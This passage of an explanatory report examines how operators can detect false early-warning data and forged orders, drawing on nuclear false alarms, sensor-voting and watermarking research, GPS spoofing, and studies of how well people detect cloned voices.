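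NORAD's staff could not tell from the display that the attack was false. The sensors' own output exposed the error, as Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, explained to President Carter in a memorandum filed with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Some sensor data also went by direct lines to the Pentagon's command center and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within sixty seconds, officers at both places had noticed things that could not be there in a real attack. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars were also working and detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that it took under six minutes to reach a firm verdict. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD declared that no attack was under way, so the two figures may refer to different events.

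By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and people still tell that story about the alarm, but the Archive calls it a distortion. Test software had somehow moved its simulated attack onto the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, they spent $16 million on a separate test center, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

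Before that center opened, test data went out as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), the second case happened because somebody set a switch the wrong way at a satellite ground station in Australia, so the false data entered at the sensor's end. A direct line from the sensor had exposed the error in November, but here it would have carried the false data too, and delivered it sooner. Everyone concerned knew of the mistake at once because the organizers had briefed every user 72 hours ahead and kept an open voice line to all of them.

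### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages all day. The messages had the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip in the equipment that composed these messages began to turn some of the zeros into twos at random. The fault first appeared on 28 May and lasted six seconds.

On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles and soon afterwards 200. Secretary of Defense Brown gave Carter the timings in *False Missile Alert* (1980). In less than two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. At six minutes the same screen showed 2,020 missiles, with the northern radars given as the source. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all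 landed. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

Officers at Strategic Air Command had telephoned NORAD near the start, and NORAD's staff said that they saw no missiles. They were right, partly because their own display happened to receive its data by another route, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. The sensors connected directly to the command posts gave better evidence. They showed no hostile launches at any point, according to a fact sheet forwarded by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser. Hart and Goldwater's interviews add that the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would follow, and that different command posts were seeing different attacks. On those grounds, all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and most of the half hour was spent finding the source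 and closing the matter formally.

The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) notes that Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles while the conference was under way. Because the report came from a separate headquarters, it could easily have been mistaken for confirmation, as the Lima controller's altitude readings were. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had declared that there was no threat.

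Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault came back. A software trap meant to catch it failed. Bomber crews started their engines again, NORAD quickly said it had no confidence in the displays, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts it below that level, as does the senators' list.

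The repairs mostly gave people a second way to check the data. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack reports to test its lines. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The command posts also kept a secure telephone line open so that staff could override a false computer warning by voice. This was called Voice Tell too, and it was a better safeguard than the form used only when the data lines failed.

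Officials have disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater deny that the United States was in any way close to unleashing nuclear war. In testimony four years after its report, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because one false feed led crews to start bomber engines twice in a week, which was a reaction but still many decisions away from sending the bombers to attack.

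### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) attributes the warning to a malfunction and says that only a doubting officer on the night shift stopped a retaliatory launch. That probably overstates the role of the officer, Stanislav Petrov. His job was to report an attack, and others would have decided how to respond.

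Most of what is known about the night comes from later recollections. No Soviet counterpart to Brown's memoranda to Carter is public, so the timings are uncertain, as is how much weight Petrov gave to the ground radars detecting nothing. Global Issues quotes the reason usually credited to him: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." If that reason decided him, he checked the alarm against his idea of what an attack would look like, not against a second sensor.

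Petrov judged the alarm false in a system that was inclined to believe such warnings. In a speech that the National Security Archive (2018) published, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles. This was sound against a malfunction, which is not designed to show a believable number. It would have been poor protection in Colorado in 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one was expected to be.

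### What would a forger have changed?

All of these alarms were accidents, and nobody was tampering with the source that showed they were false. The table presents each one as a hypothetical attack in which an adversary controls either the feed that was actually false (access level 1) or the whole network (level 2).

| Alarm | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Resolved by the direct sensor displays, as it was | Not resolved on screen, because the direct displays show the same attack |
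| June 1980 | Resolved the same way, but without the clue of mismatched numbers | Not resolved on screen |
| 6 March 1980 | Resolved only when the radars fail to find the missiles, or by voice | Not resolved on screen, but possibly by voice |
| September 1983 | As for March 1980, and the adversary would show more than five missiles | Not resolved on screen |

At level 1, how well operators can detect false data depends largely on which feed the adversary controls. Satellite data contradicted a false summary from NORAD within a minute, because the satellites should already have detected the launches. False satellite data would go unchallenged until the missiles were due to appear on radar. In 1980, the northern radars reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts depended on its computers for radar evidence of intercontinental missiles, although they received satellite and coastal radar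 data directly.

Even though the alarm was resolved, an adversary at level 1 would also have triggered precautions that the other side could see. Under the American procedure, retaliation requires warnings from two kinds of sensor, but one is enough for precautions such as starting engines or getting a command post into the air. Acting on one is sensible when a missile from a submarine may be minutes away. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might read an American alert as a threat and set off a chain reaction. The Pentagon official who answered could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

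At level 2, comparing screens would not have resolved any of the alarms. On 3 June, NORAD's staff denied the attack because their own screen showed none. At level 2 the telephone would still work, but the staff would have seen the attack too and confirmed it. A call to the crew of a radar station is more useful, provided that the crew can read the radar's output before it enters the network.

False alarms can also help an adversary hide an attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. The controllers had handled the false data well, but Hart and Goldwater doubted whether they could have coped with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. In 1980 the concern was that this could happen by chance, but an intruder could cause it deliberately.

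### China and the fusion of sensors

China has large warning radars and infrared satellites, the equipment needed for dual phenomenology, but it is less clear whether it requires both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, argue that it probably does not. Early warning counterstrike means launching a counterattack after detecting incoming missiles but before they explode, which leaves little time for checking. They cite a Chinese military textbook that stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that Chinese researchers worried mainly about missing an attack, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. When Chinese researchers do discuss false alarms, they mostly propose better signal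 processing and seldom political or procedural safeguards.

The evidence is indirect, and Richter and Tom say that nobody can be highly confident either way. Engineers writing in engineering journals will naturally propose technical solutions. Some Chinese military writers have also shown concern about false alarms. One used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation in the military's newspaper, and a retired senior colonel has warned that higher readiness among the nuclear powers makes false alarms more likely. Still, China's silence about a two-sensor rule is some evidence that it lacks one. American senators described the US rule in a published report in 1980, and a government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have reason to do the same.

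Richter and Tom also argue that fusion could reduce the benefit of having two kinds of sensor. Fusion uses software, often machine learning, to combine the readings of many sensors into one verdict, so an operator who receives only the verdict may not be able to trace it back to a satellite or a radar.

Fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors, dampens the noise of any single sensor, keeps working when one fails, and detects missiles sooner. It can also reject false tracks that a person would struggle to check. The software takes the path that a satellite reports, predicts where the missile should enter a radar's view, and drops the track if the radar searches there and finds nothing. No crew could do this by comparing screens on a day with hundreds of missiles in the air. Routine launches also let the software identify faulty sensors, because their readings repeatedly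 differ from those of the others. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

A small calculation shows both the gain and the danger of combining the sensors' evidence. Suppose the software calculates how many times more likely each sensor's reading is if there is an attack than if there is none. If the sensors err independently, the software can multiply these ratios. Suppose also that the fused system raises an alarm when the product reaches 10,000, while a two-sensor rule requires a ratio of at least 100 from each sensor.

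| Satellite ratio | Radar ratio | Fused result | Fused alarm? | Two-sensor alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 400 | 12,000 | Yes | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1/100 | 10,000 | Yes | No |

The middle row shows the advantage of fusion. A dim missile gives the satellite only weak evidence, but the radar evidence makes up for it, whereas the rigid rule misses a real attack. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so this may be the usual situation for them. In the last row, the radar detects nothing, which lowers the odds of an attack a hundredfold, but the satellite evidence is so strong that the total still reaches the threshold. An adversary who controls the satellite feed can produce that row at will, and an operator who sees only the total of 10,000 cannot tell it from the first row.

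Designers can limit the damage by capping what any one sensor may contribute. With a cap of 1,000, the result in the last row falls to 10. Designers can also keep separate infrared and radar verdicts beside the fused one, each from its own software. Richter and Tom would take such separate verdicts as a sign that China does have a two-sensor rule. Operators therefore keep the benefit of two sensors after fusion if they can still see each sensor's verdict separately. NORAD's computers were already combining data from many sensors in 1979, and the officers who caught the error used displays that bypassed those computers.

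## Can operators find out which sensors are giving false readings?

When two displays disagree, an operator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. With more sensors, the operator can work out which readings are false, as long as the adversary hasn't corrupted too many sensors.

### Outvoting false sensors

Suppose an aircraft at 10,000 feet carries five independent altimeters. Three give genuine readings of 9,980, 10,000 and 10,020 feet, and an adversary has set the other two to 4,000. The average of the five is 7,600, which is 2,400 feet too low, and more extreme false readings could have moved it anywhere. The median, or middle reading, is 9,980. Two false readings among five can never push the median outside the range of the genuine ones, because the lowest three readings must include a genuine one, and so must the highest three.

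If the adversary forges a third altimeter, three of the five show 4,000 feet and the median is 4,000. A better rule for comparing the readings would not let the pilot identify the forged altimeters, because an aircraft that really is at 4,000 feet, with two altimeters forged to show 10,000, could have the same five readings.

Here *f* is the number of false sensors rather than a probability. Operators need 2*f* + 1 sensors to recover the true value, but only *f* + 1 to detect that something is wrong, because one correct reading is enough to contradict the false ones. Detection may be all they need if they can safely delay acting while someone investigates.

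The count assumes that no common cause links the sensors and that the operator has an upper limit for *f*. The operator can't confirm either assumption from the panel. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* that voting methods commonly assume more than half the sensors are honest, and can do very badly when they aren't. If the number of sensors giving false readings is unknown, no method based on medians or trimmed averages can guarantee an accurate result.

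### Sensors that measure different things

Few machines carry five copies of one instrument. A drone is more likely to have a satellite receiver, a barometer, an inertial unit (which senses acceleration and rotation) and a camera, and only the way the drone moves relates their readings to one another. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many false sensors such a system can withstand. In their model,

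*x*(*t* + 1) = *A x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *x* is the drone's state, such as its position and speed, and *A* is the rule that turns one moment's state into the next. The sensor readings are *y*, and *C* determines what each sensor would read if nobody interfered. The adversary adds an error *e* to the readings. This error can be any size for a sensor giving false readings and is zero for the rest.

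For any two different states in which the drone might have started, some sensors would eventually read differently and others would always read the same. A computer can recover the true state despite *f* false sensors exactly when, for every such pair of states, more than 2*f* sensors would read differently. If only 2*f* would, the adversary could make half of them match the wrong state, leaving *f* readings for each state and no way to tell which is true. So *f* must be less than half the number of sensors. Five sensors can withstand at most two false ones, as with the altimeters, and Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of *A* and *C* reaches this maximum.

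A simple drone is one of the exceptions. Suppose three of its sensors measure its position along a road and two measure its speed. Two drones a mile apart that move at the same speed will always give the same speed readings, so only the position sensors can distinguish them. Three is more than 2 × 1 but less than 2 × 2, so this drone can withstand only one false sensor, even though it has five sensors in total.

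Fawzi and colleagues also show how an operator can regain the ability to handle a second false sensor. Suppose an onboard autopilot, which receives correct readings, always steers the drone back toward a set route. The drone's speed then depends on how far it has strayed, so the speed sensors reveal something about its position. Because all five sensors now help determine position, an operator on the ground who receives their readings over a corrupted link can cope with two false ones. Knowing where the flight began also helps, because the operator can then calculate position by adding up speed over time.

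The theorem assumes an exactly known linear system, sensors without noise and an adversary who attacks the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than the calculation. That is reasonable if the adversary has to break into each device, but less so if they can use a radio transmitter. Real sensors also have noise, which lets an adversary hide small falsifications. To find out how many false sensors a system can withstand, an engineer may have to check every subset of its sensors, and 20 sensors have about a million subsets.

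Fang and colleagues let the adversary change which sensors are false, and how many, at every step. Their software learns from genuine data what a normal sequence of readings looks like and discards whatever doesn't fit. They note that an adversary can get past this check by sending readings from a normal journey that the vehicle is not making, so they also compare each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings that the software classified as genuine. In their experiments, this worked about as well as knowing which sensors were false, as long as the adversary did not know the details of the defense. Against an adversary who did, they needed further checks, which reduced the worst errors but did not eliminate them. Because the prediction depends on earlier readings, it also gives little help to an operator whose readings were false from the start.

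### Several command posts that must agree

The discussion so far has assumed that one person sees all the readings. But a warning system sends its data to several command posts, and a corrupted source can send each post different data, as happened in June 1980 because of a faulty chip. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how many parties are needed for the honest ones to act alike. The US Army's ballistic missile defense command helped sponsor their work. They described the parties as generals, some of them traitors, who communicate only by messenger.

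A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. The first received "attack", but the second reports having received "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

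Adding a fourth party solves this, because the three lieutenants can tell one another what they received and each follow the majority. In general, tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 parties.

| False sources | Sensors needed to notice | Sensors needed to recover the true value | Parties needed to agree by unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

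The traffic grows even faster. By the method in the paper, one order takes 9 messages among four parties and 156 among seven.

In the Byzantine generals problem, unforgeable signatures remove the need for extra parties. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants discover the contradiction when they pass his signed orders to one another. Signed messages work with any number of traitors, so a warning network with few command posts gains more from good signatures than from another post.

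The posts can still all agree on a false value. If an adversary deceives a radar with a false echo, the radar sends the same false reading, properly signed, to every post, and they all agree on it. Lamport and colleagues note, in discussing missile defense, that their method only ensures that all the working computers use the same input, so an important input also needs redundant radars.

### Testing sensors with a secret signal

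Voting fails at access level 2, where the adversary can make every sensor on the network agree. The operator can still disturb the machine slightly and check whether the readings change. This detects replayed recordings, such as the loop of normal readings used by Stuxnet. In the abstract of CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, Bruno Sinopoli, a control engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compares such attacks to intruders recording and replaying security video.

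A recording is hard to recognize because it was once genuine, so its averages and fluctuations are right. In some systems it gradually drifts away from what the controller expects, and an ordinary detector notices. In others, the detector raises an alarm during a replay no more often than it does by mistake on a normal day. Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy in 2009, and Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out its mathematics. The controller adds a small secret signal *s* to its normal command *u*₀ at each step *k*:

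*u*(*k*) = *u*₀(*k*) + *s*(*k*)

The signal is random, with an average of zero and a variance of *Q*. Since the controller knows *s*, it can predict how the sensors should respond. For one sensor, let *y* be the reading, *ŷ* the prediction and *P* the normal variance of the difference between them. The detector calculates

*g*(*k*) = (*y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*))² / *P*

With honest readings, *g* averages 1. During a replay it averages

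1 + 2*U* / *P*

where *U* is the variance that the secret signal causes in the reading. The factor of two is there because a recording is wrong twice over. It lacks the response to the present signal, and it contains the response to the signal sent when the adversary recorded it.

The signal makes control worse, since the controller keeps pushing the machine slightly off its best course. In the standard measure of control cost, which adds up squared deviations and squared effort, the extra cost is

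(*V* + *B*²*S*) *Q*

where *V* is the price of effort, *B* is how strongly a command moves the machine, and *S* is the price of the deviations that follow. Both *U* and the extra cost are proportional to *Q*, so doubling the rise in *g* doubles the price.

If a secret signal's effect on each reading has half the variance of the ordinary error and fades before the next reading, a replay doubles the average of *g* from 1 to 2. A detector might add up *g* over ten readings at a time and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 18.3, which happens with genuine readings once in 20 times. If the errors follow the normal distribution, a replay sets off the alarm in about half of these groups. Over five groups, the detector would miss a replay only about once in 40 times, but genuine readings would set off at least one false alarm 23% of the time. To detect a replay sooner, an operator needs a stronger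 signal or has to accept more false alarms.

In *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022) also tried the method on real equipment, a water-distribution testbed called WADI, where they had to solve several practical problems.

The test assumes that the adversary cannot imitate the response. An adversary who learns the secret signal and has a good model of the machine can calculate what the sensors should show. At level 2 the signal may be easy to learn, because the commands may travel over the network that the adversary controls. An adversary who can read the real sensors doesn't need the signal. Those sensors' readings already contain the right response, so the adversary only has to subtract the effect of the sabotage, as the model predicts it, and pass on the rest. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle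 Cyber Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2016) re-examined the scheme and, as Liu and colleagues report, found that it fails against adversaries who know the physical system as well as the network.

Defenders can try to make the adversary's model go out of date. Besides the secret signal, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss a "moving target" approach, in which the defender changes how the system itself behaves. This makes the system harder to imitate, but the defender has to keep the changes secret and off the network.

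### Test inputs on a simulated drone

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, September 2026) applied active testing to a simulated drone. Two of the drone's position sensors, a satellite receiver and a lidar (which measures distances with a laser), gave false readings at the same time. The adversary knew the drone's dynamics, controller and alarm threshold, and kept the errors just small enough to avoid an alarm. The drone visibly left its course, but its ordinary detector raised no alarm.

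The method first sorts the sensors into secure and suspicious ones. The software uses the secure sensors' readings and known limits on noise to calculate every state the drone could be in, then the range of readings each suspicious sensor could give if its data were not falsified. It then adds small accelerations to the steering, chosen to move this range away from the range of readings the adversary would produce. If a suspicious sensor's reading falls outside the range calculated for it, the software marks that sensor as false.

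As long as the noise stays within its limits and the sensors assumed to be secure are secure, an uncompromised sensor can't give a reading outside its range, so the method never flags one wrongly. But it misses false readings that stay inside the range.

Larger accelerations separate the ranges better but disturb the flight more. For the simulated drone, the advance calculation could not promise separation with accelerations below 1.47 metres per second squared, and did promise it above 2.94. Tian and colleagues used 2, about a fifth of gravity, and so relied on the simulation to show whether it was enough. The drone took ten readings a second, and the test could last up to 50 steps, or five seconds:

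| Strength of the attack | Satellite receiver exposed | Lidar exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Step 17 | Step 46 |
| 0.9 | Step 7 | Step 14 |

The weaker attack was harder to detect, and the test identified the lidar as the false sensor only four steps before time ran out. A patient adversary who falsified the readings less might have gone undetected.

The assumption about secure sensors matters more than these timings. The simulation assumes that the inertial unit and the barometer are secure. They give speed and height but no horizontal position, so the software has to carry the position forward from the start of the test. The simulation also treats the inertial unit as if it measured speed directly, with a fixed limit on its error. A real unit measures acceleration, and its errors in speed and position grow with time. The simulated adversary, despite its knowledge, also ignores the test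 accelerations when it invents its readings, though someone who could read the steering commands would take them into account.

The method is suited to defending against an adversary at level 1, or one who has corrupted several feeds but not all. Against an adversary at level 2, the operator would need to receive the secure readings by a route outside the network.

### When satellite navigation lies

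Aircraft crews meet false readings every day, usually because they are flying near a war. Jamming drowns out the weak signals of navigation satellites such as GPS, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that give the wrong position and time. Hunt (2026) explains in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that armed forces mostly aim these transmissions at drones and missiles, but airliners receive them too. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks the interference, told CNN that it affects around 900 flights a day.

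In Latvia, reported cases of GPS interference rose from 26 in 2022 to 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). Latvia had 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than in the same period a year earlier. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports in 2025 and 421 in January and February 2026. These figures include all kinds of interference, so they do not show how often crews saw a false position rather than losing the signal.

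One false satellite signal can affect many systems in an aircraft. IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment* lists the systems that use satellite position or time, including the flight management computer, the terrain warning system, the data link to controllers and the broadcasts that report the aircraft's position. These broadcasts can repeat the problem on the Aeroperú flight, because a controller without radar will see the same false position as the crew and confirm it.

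Crews therefore look for disagreement with instruments that don't use satellites. Boeing (2026) lists a shift in time or date and an abnormal gap between ground speed and airspeed among the signs of interference. A guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), updated in March 2026, tells pilots to cross-check against other sources and report suspected interference to controllers at once. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide also warns that the effects can persist, so a crew can't assume the instruments are right again once the signal returns.

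The main fallbacks are inertial navigation, radar and radio beacons on the ground. An inertial unit receives no signals that anyone could forge, but it needs an accurate starting position, and its error grows over time. *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024), written by an industry working group, tells crews to align the unit fully before each flight into a known spoofing area. Beacons don't drift, but somebody has to build and maintain them. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

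Drones can make similar comparisons automatically. Tian and colleagues cite methods that check the satellite position against the inertial unit, the drone's estimated movement against successive camera images, and lidar against a camera. A sudden false jump in position is easy to catch because the inertial unit measures no matching acceleration, but a slow shift is much harder to detect. If the inertial unit's error grows by a mile an hour, a forger who shifts the satellite position more slowly than that stays within the error. Most of these methods also work only for one particular pair of sensors and assume that only one sensor is giving false readings.

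Airliner crews have coped well with spoofing so far, but most of it has been crude and aimed at other targets. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told CNN that crews can tell when someone is spoofing them. This is weak evidence of how an operator would fare against an adversary who had studied the operator's instruments and chosen a believable error.

As a side effect, even crude spoofing sets off false terrain warnings, so crews suddenly hear an order to pull up while the aircraft is at a safe height. One pilot told CNN that crews sometimes have to switch the alarm off. Hay worries that this is becoming normal and that pilots will stop trusting systems they need. The same concern appears in the FAA guide, and the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* lists delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the effects on pilots.

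GPS interference can also contribute to a disaster without being its primary cause. On 25 December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near Grozny. They failed twice to land in fog and turned back. The aircraft later lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin has since said that Russian air-defense missiles, fired at a drone, were responsible. Figuet says the interference kept the crew from landing where they should have, though he does not regard it as the primary cause.

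Under the 2024 guidance, crews prepare for terrain warnings before takeoff, including when to override them, and review how the two kinds differ. The look-ahead kind compares the satellite position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a warning over open sea. The basic kind relies on the radio altimeter, which gave correct readings on the Aeroperú flight.

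## Can a voice call or a meeting prove that an order is real?

An operator with accurate data still has to know whether an order to act is real. The oldest check is to hear the order from somebody whose voice the operator knows. This is recognition, a judgment about who is speaking. Authentication also shows that nobody has changed the message. If an adversary plays a recording from last week in which the commander said "yes, go ahead" about another strike, the operator will recognize the voice correctly and still carry out a false order.

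A voice is also weaker evidence of who is speaking than the word "voiceprint" suggests. Unlike a fingerprint, a voice varies each time a person speaks, and it changes with mood, age, microphone and line. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Bell Laboratories, where researchers hoped during the Second World War to identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio. Their classified report treated a voice as a set of clues to weigh together and gave no error rates. A cruder method, comparing printed images of speech by eye, became famous in the 1960s with a claimed success rate of 99.65%, but forensic specialists have since rejected it.

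The table lists the usual ways to confirm an order, from weakest to strongest, with what an adversary needs to forge each one.

| Method | What a forger needs | Access level at which it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar voice | A short recording of the speaker and a way to reach the operator | Below level 1 |
| Callback to a known number | Control of the telephone route or the list of numbers | 3, or 2 if the telephones run over the network |
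| Shared code word | One chance to read or overhear the word | 2 if anyone has sent it over the network, otherwise 3 |
| Challenge and reply from a one-time list | A copy of the list, or control of the line while the real parties talk | 3 |
| Coded order checked against sealed material | A copy of the material, or help from someone who holds it | None of the three alone |
| Meeting in person | A corrupt officer or a convincing human impostor | None of the three alone |

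The table covers forged orders only, not genuine orders from a deceived commander.

### Can listeners tell a cloned voice from a real one?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports an experiment in which 304 people heard pairs of short recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. A commercial service cloned the voices of 220 speakers, using only two recordings of each. When both recordings were real and came from one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two real people with similar voices.

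Recognizing a voice is stronger evidence of identity the more likely listeners are to accept the real speaker than an impostor. Going by these medians, listeners were nine times as likely to accept the real speaker as a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times as likely to accept the real speaker as a clone. Voice recognition used to be fairly good evidence, but cloning has removed most of its value.

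Those listeners did not know that some voices were artificial. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked them to pick out the artificial ones. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, and did somewhat better with longer clips. The clips averaged only about five seconds, and the speakers were strangers. An officer who has worked with a commander for years may well do better, though a noisy radio link would reduce that advantage. Some artificial faces seem more human than real ones, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that artificial voices do not yet.

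The largest study is Müller and Choong (2026), *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Its 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgments in an online game that played one clip at a time, half of them fake, from 138 speech systems. Müller and Choong compared the results with a similar game from 2021:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Correct on genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

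The overall detection rate for fakes stayed steady even though the systems that produced them changed. Participants spotted only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest systems for a forger to obtain. The game was more likely to show fakes that earlier players had found hard to spot, so the overall rate should not be expected in the field.

Müller and Choong attribute the fall in accuracy on genuine speech to growing skepticism. This is plausible, but the 2026 game drew its genuine clips partly from collections that did not exist in 2021, so the different recordings may explain some of the fall. The players also chose to take part, and nobody knows how many had played the earlier version.

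In the 2026 figures, listeners judged 64.1% of genuine voice clips to be genuine, but also 28.8% of fakes. A listener's judgment that a voice is genuine therefore raises the odds that it is by a factor of only 2.2, or about 1.7 against fakes from commercial systems. An operator who had good reason to doubt an order before the call should still doubt it afterwards.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half of them in artificial voices, and classified 37.5% correctly. The researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so this score can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss, but their further analysis found almost no ability to distinguish the two kinds of voice. The study is small, with only two human speakers, and it used generic artificial voices rather than copies of real people, so it doesn't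 show whether people would recognize a commander. The reasons participants gave are more useful. They took pauses, "um" and small stumbles as signs of a human, although the researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice.

Training helps people detect fake voices only a little better. In the online game, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, then stopped rising. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) also found modest gains from training and concluded that unaided hearing is not enough. Software does better, and the detector that Müller and Choong ran beside their players was right 94.5% of the time. But such detectors often do badly on speech from systems that are new to them, and a forger can test a recording on a detector before using the recording.

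### When the operator disbelieves a real order

The figures for genuine speech suggest that operators may reject real orders, whereas most warnings about cloned voices concern false orders that someone obeys. If one spoken order in 100 were forged, and an operator judged voices as the players did in 2026, then out of 10,000 orders the operator would reject about 71 of the 100 forgeries and about 3,550 of the 9,900 genuine orders, so 98 percent of the rejections would be mistakes.

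Half the clips in the game were fake, whereas real operators expect most of their orders to be genuine, so they would not reject a third of them. But an operator who is more willing to trust a voice also accepts more forgeries.

An adversary can make operators distrust real orders without producing a convincing forgery. A unit that discovered a few crude fakes, planted for it to find, would learn to distrust its commander's voice. When the real commander then calls to stop a mistaken strike, the operator may refuse to listen. Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners mistook human voices for artificial ones as well as the reverse. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was that the voice was artificial, and many listeners were confident in that answer.

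An operator could obey any spoken order to hold and demand proof only for an order to release. That is sensible when waiting does little harm. During an attack, however, an adversary could easily stop the defense by faking an order to hold. Both kinds of order need a check that does not depend on how the speaker sounds.

### What would a callback have changed at Arup?

An operator can check an order by ending the call and calling the supposed sender back on a number known beforehand. The best-known case for such callbacks comes from business.

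In January 2024 a clerk in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the company's British head office. It invited the clerk to a video conference about confidential transactions, in which every other participant was fake. The clerk suspected fraud at first but dropped the suspicion because the others looked and sounded like colleagues, according to Arshad (2026) in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. Police told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that the clerk then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million). Tech Monitor reports that the company, the engineering firm Arup, confirmed to the Financial Times that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

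*LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, reports the police's conclusion that the fraudsters had made the conference in advance from public video and audio. The fraudsters played the recording, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The clerk never had an exchange with anyone on the screen, although people often retell the case as a live conversation with artificial colleagues. One unexpected question would therefore probably have exposed the fraud.

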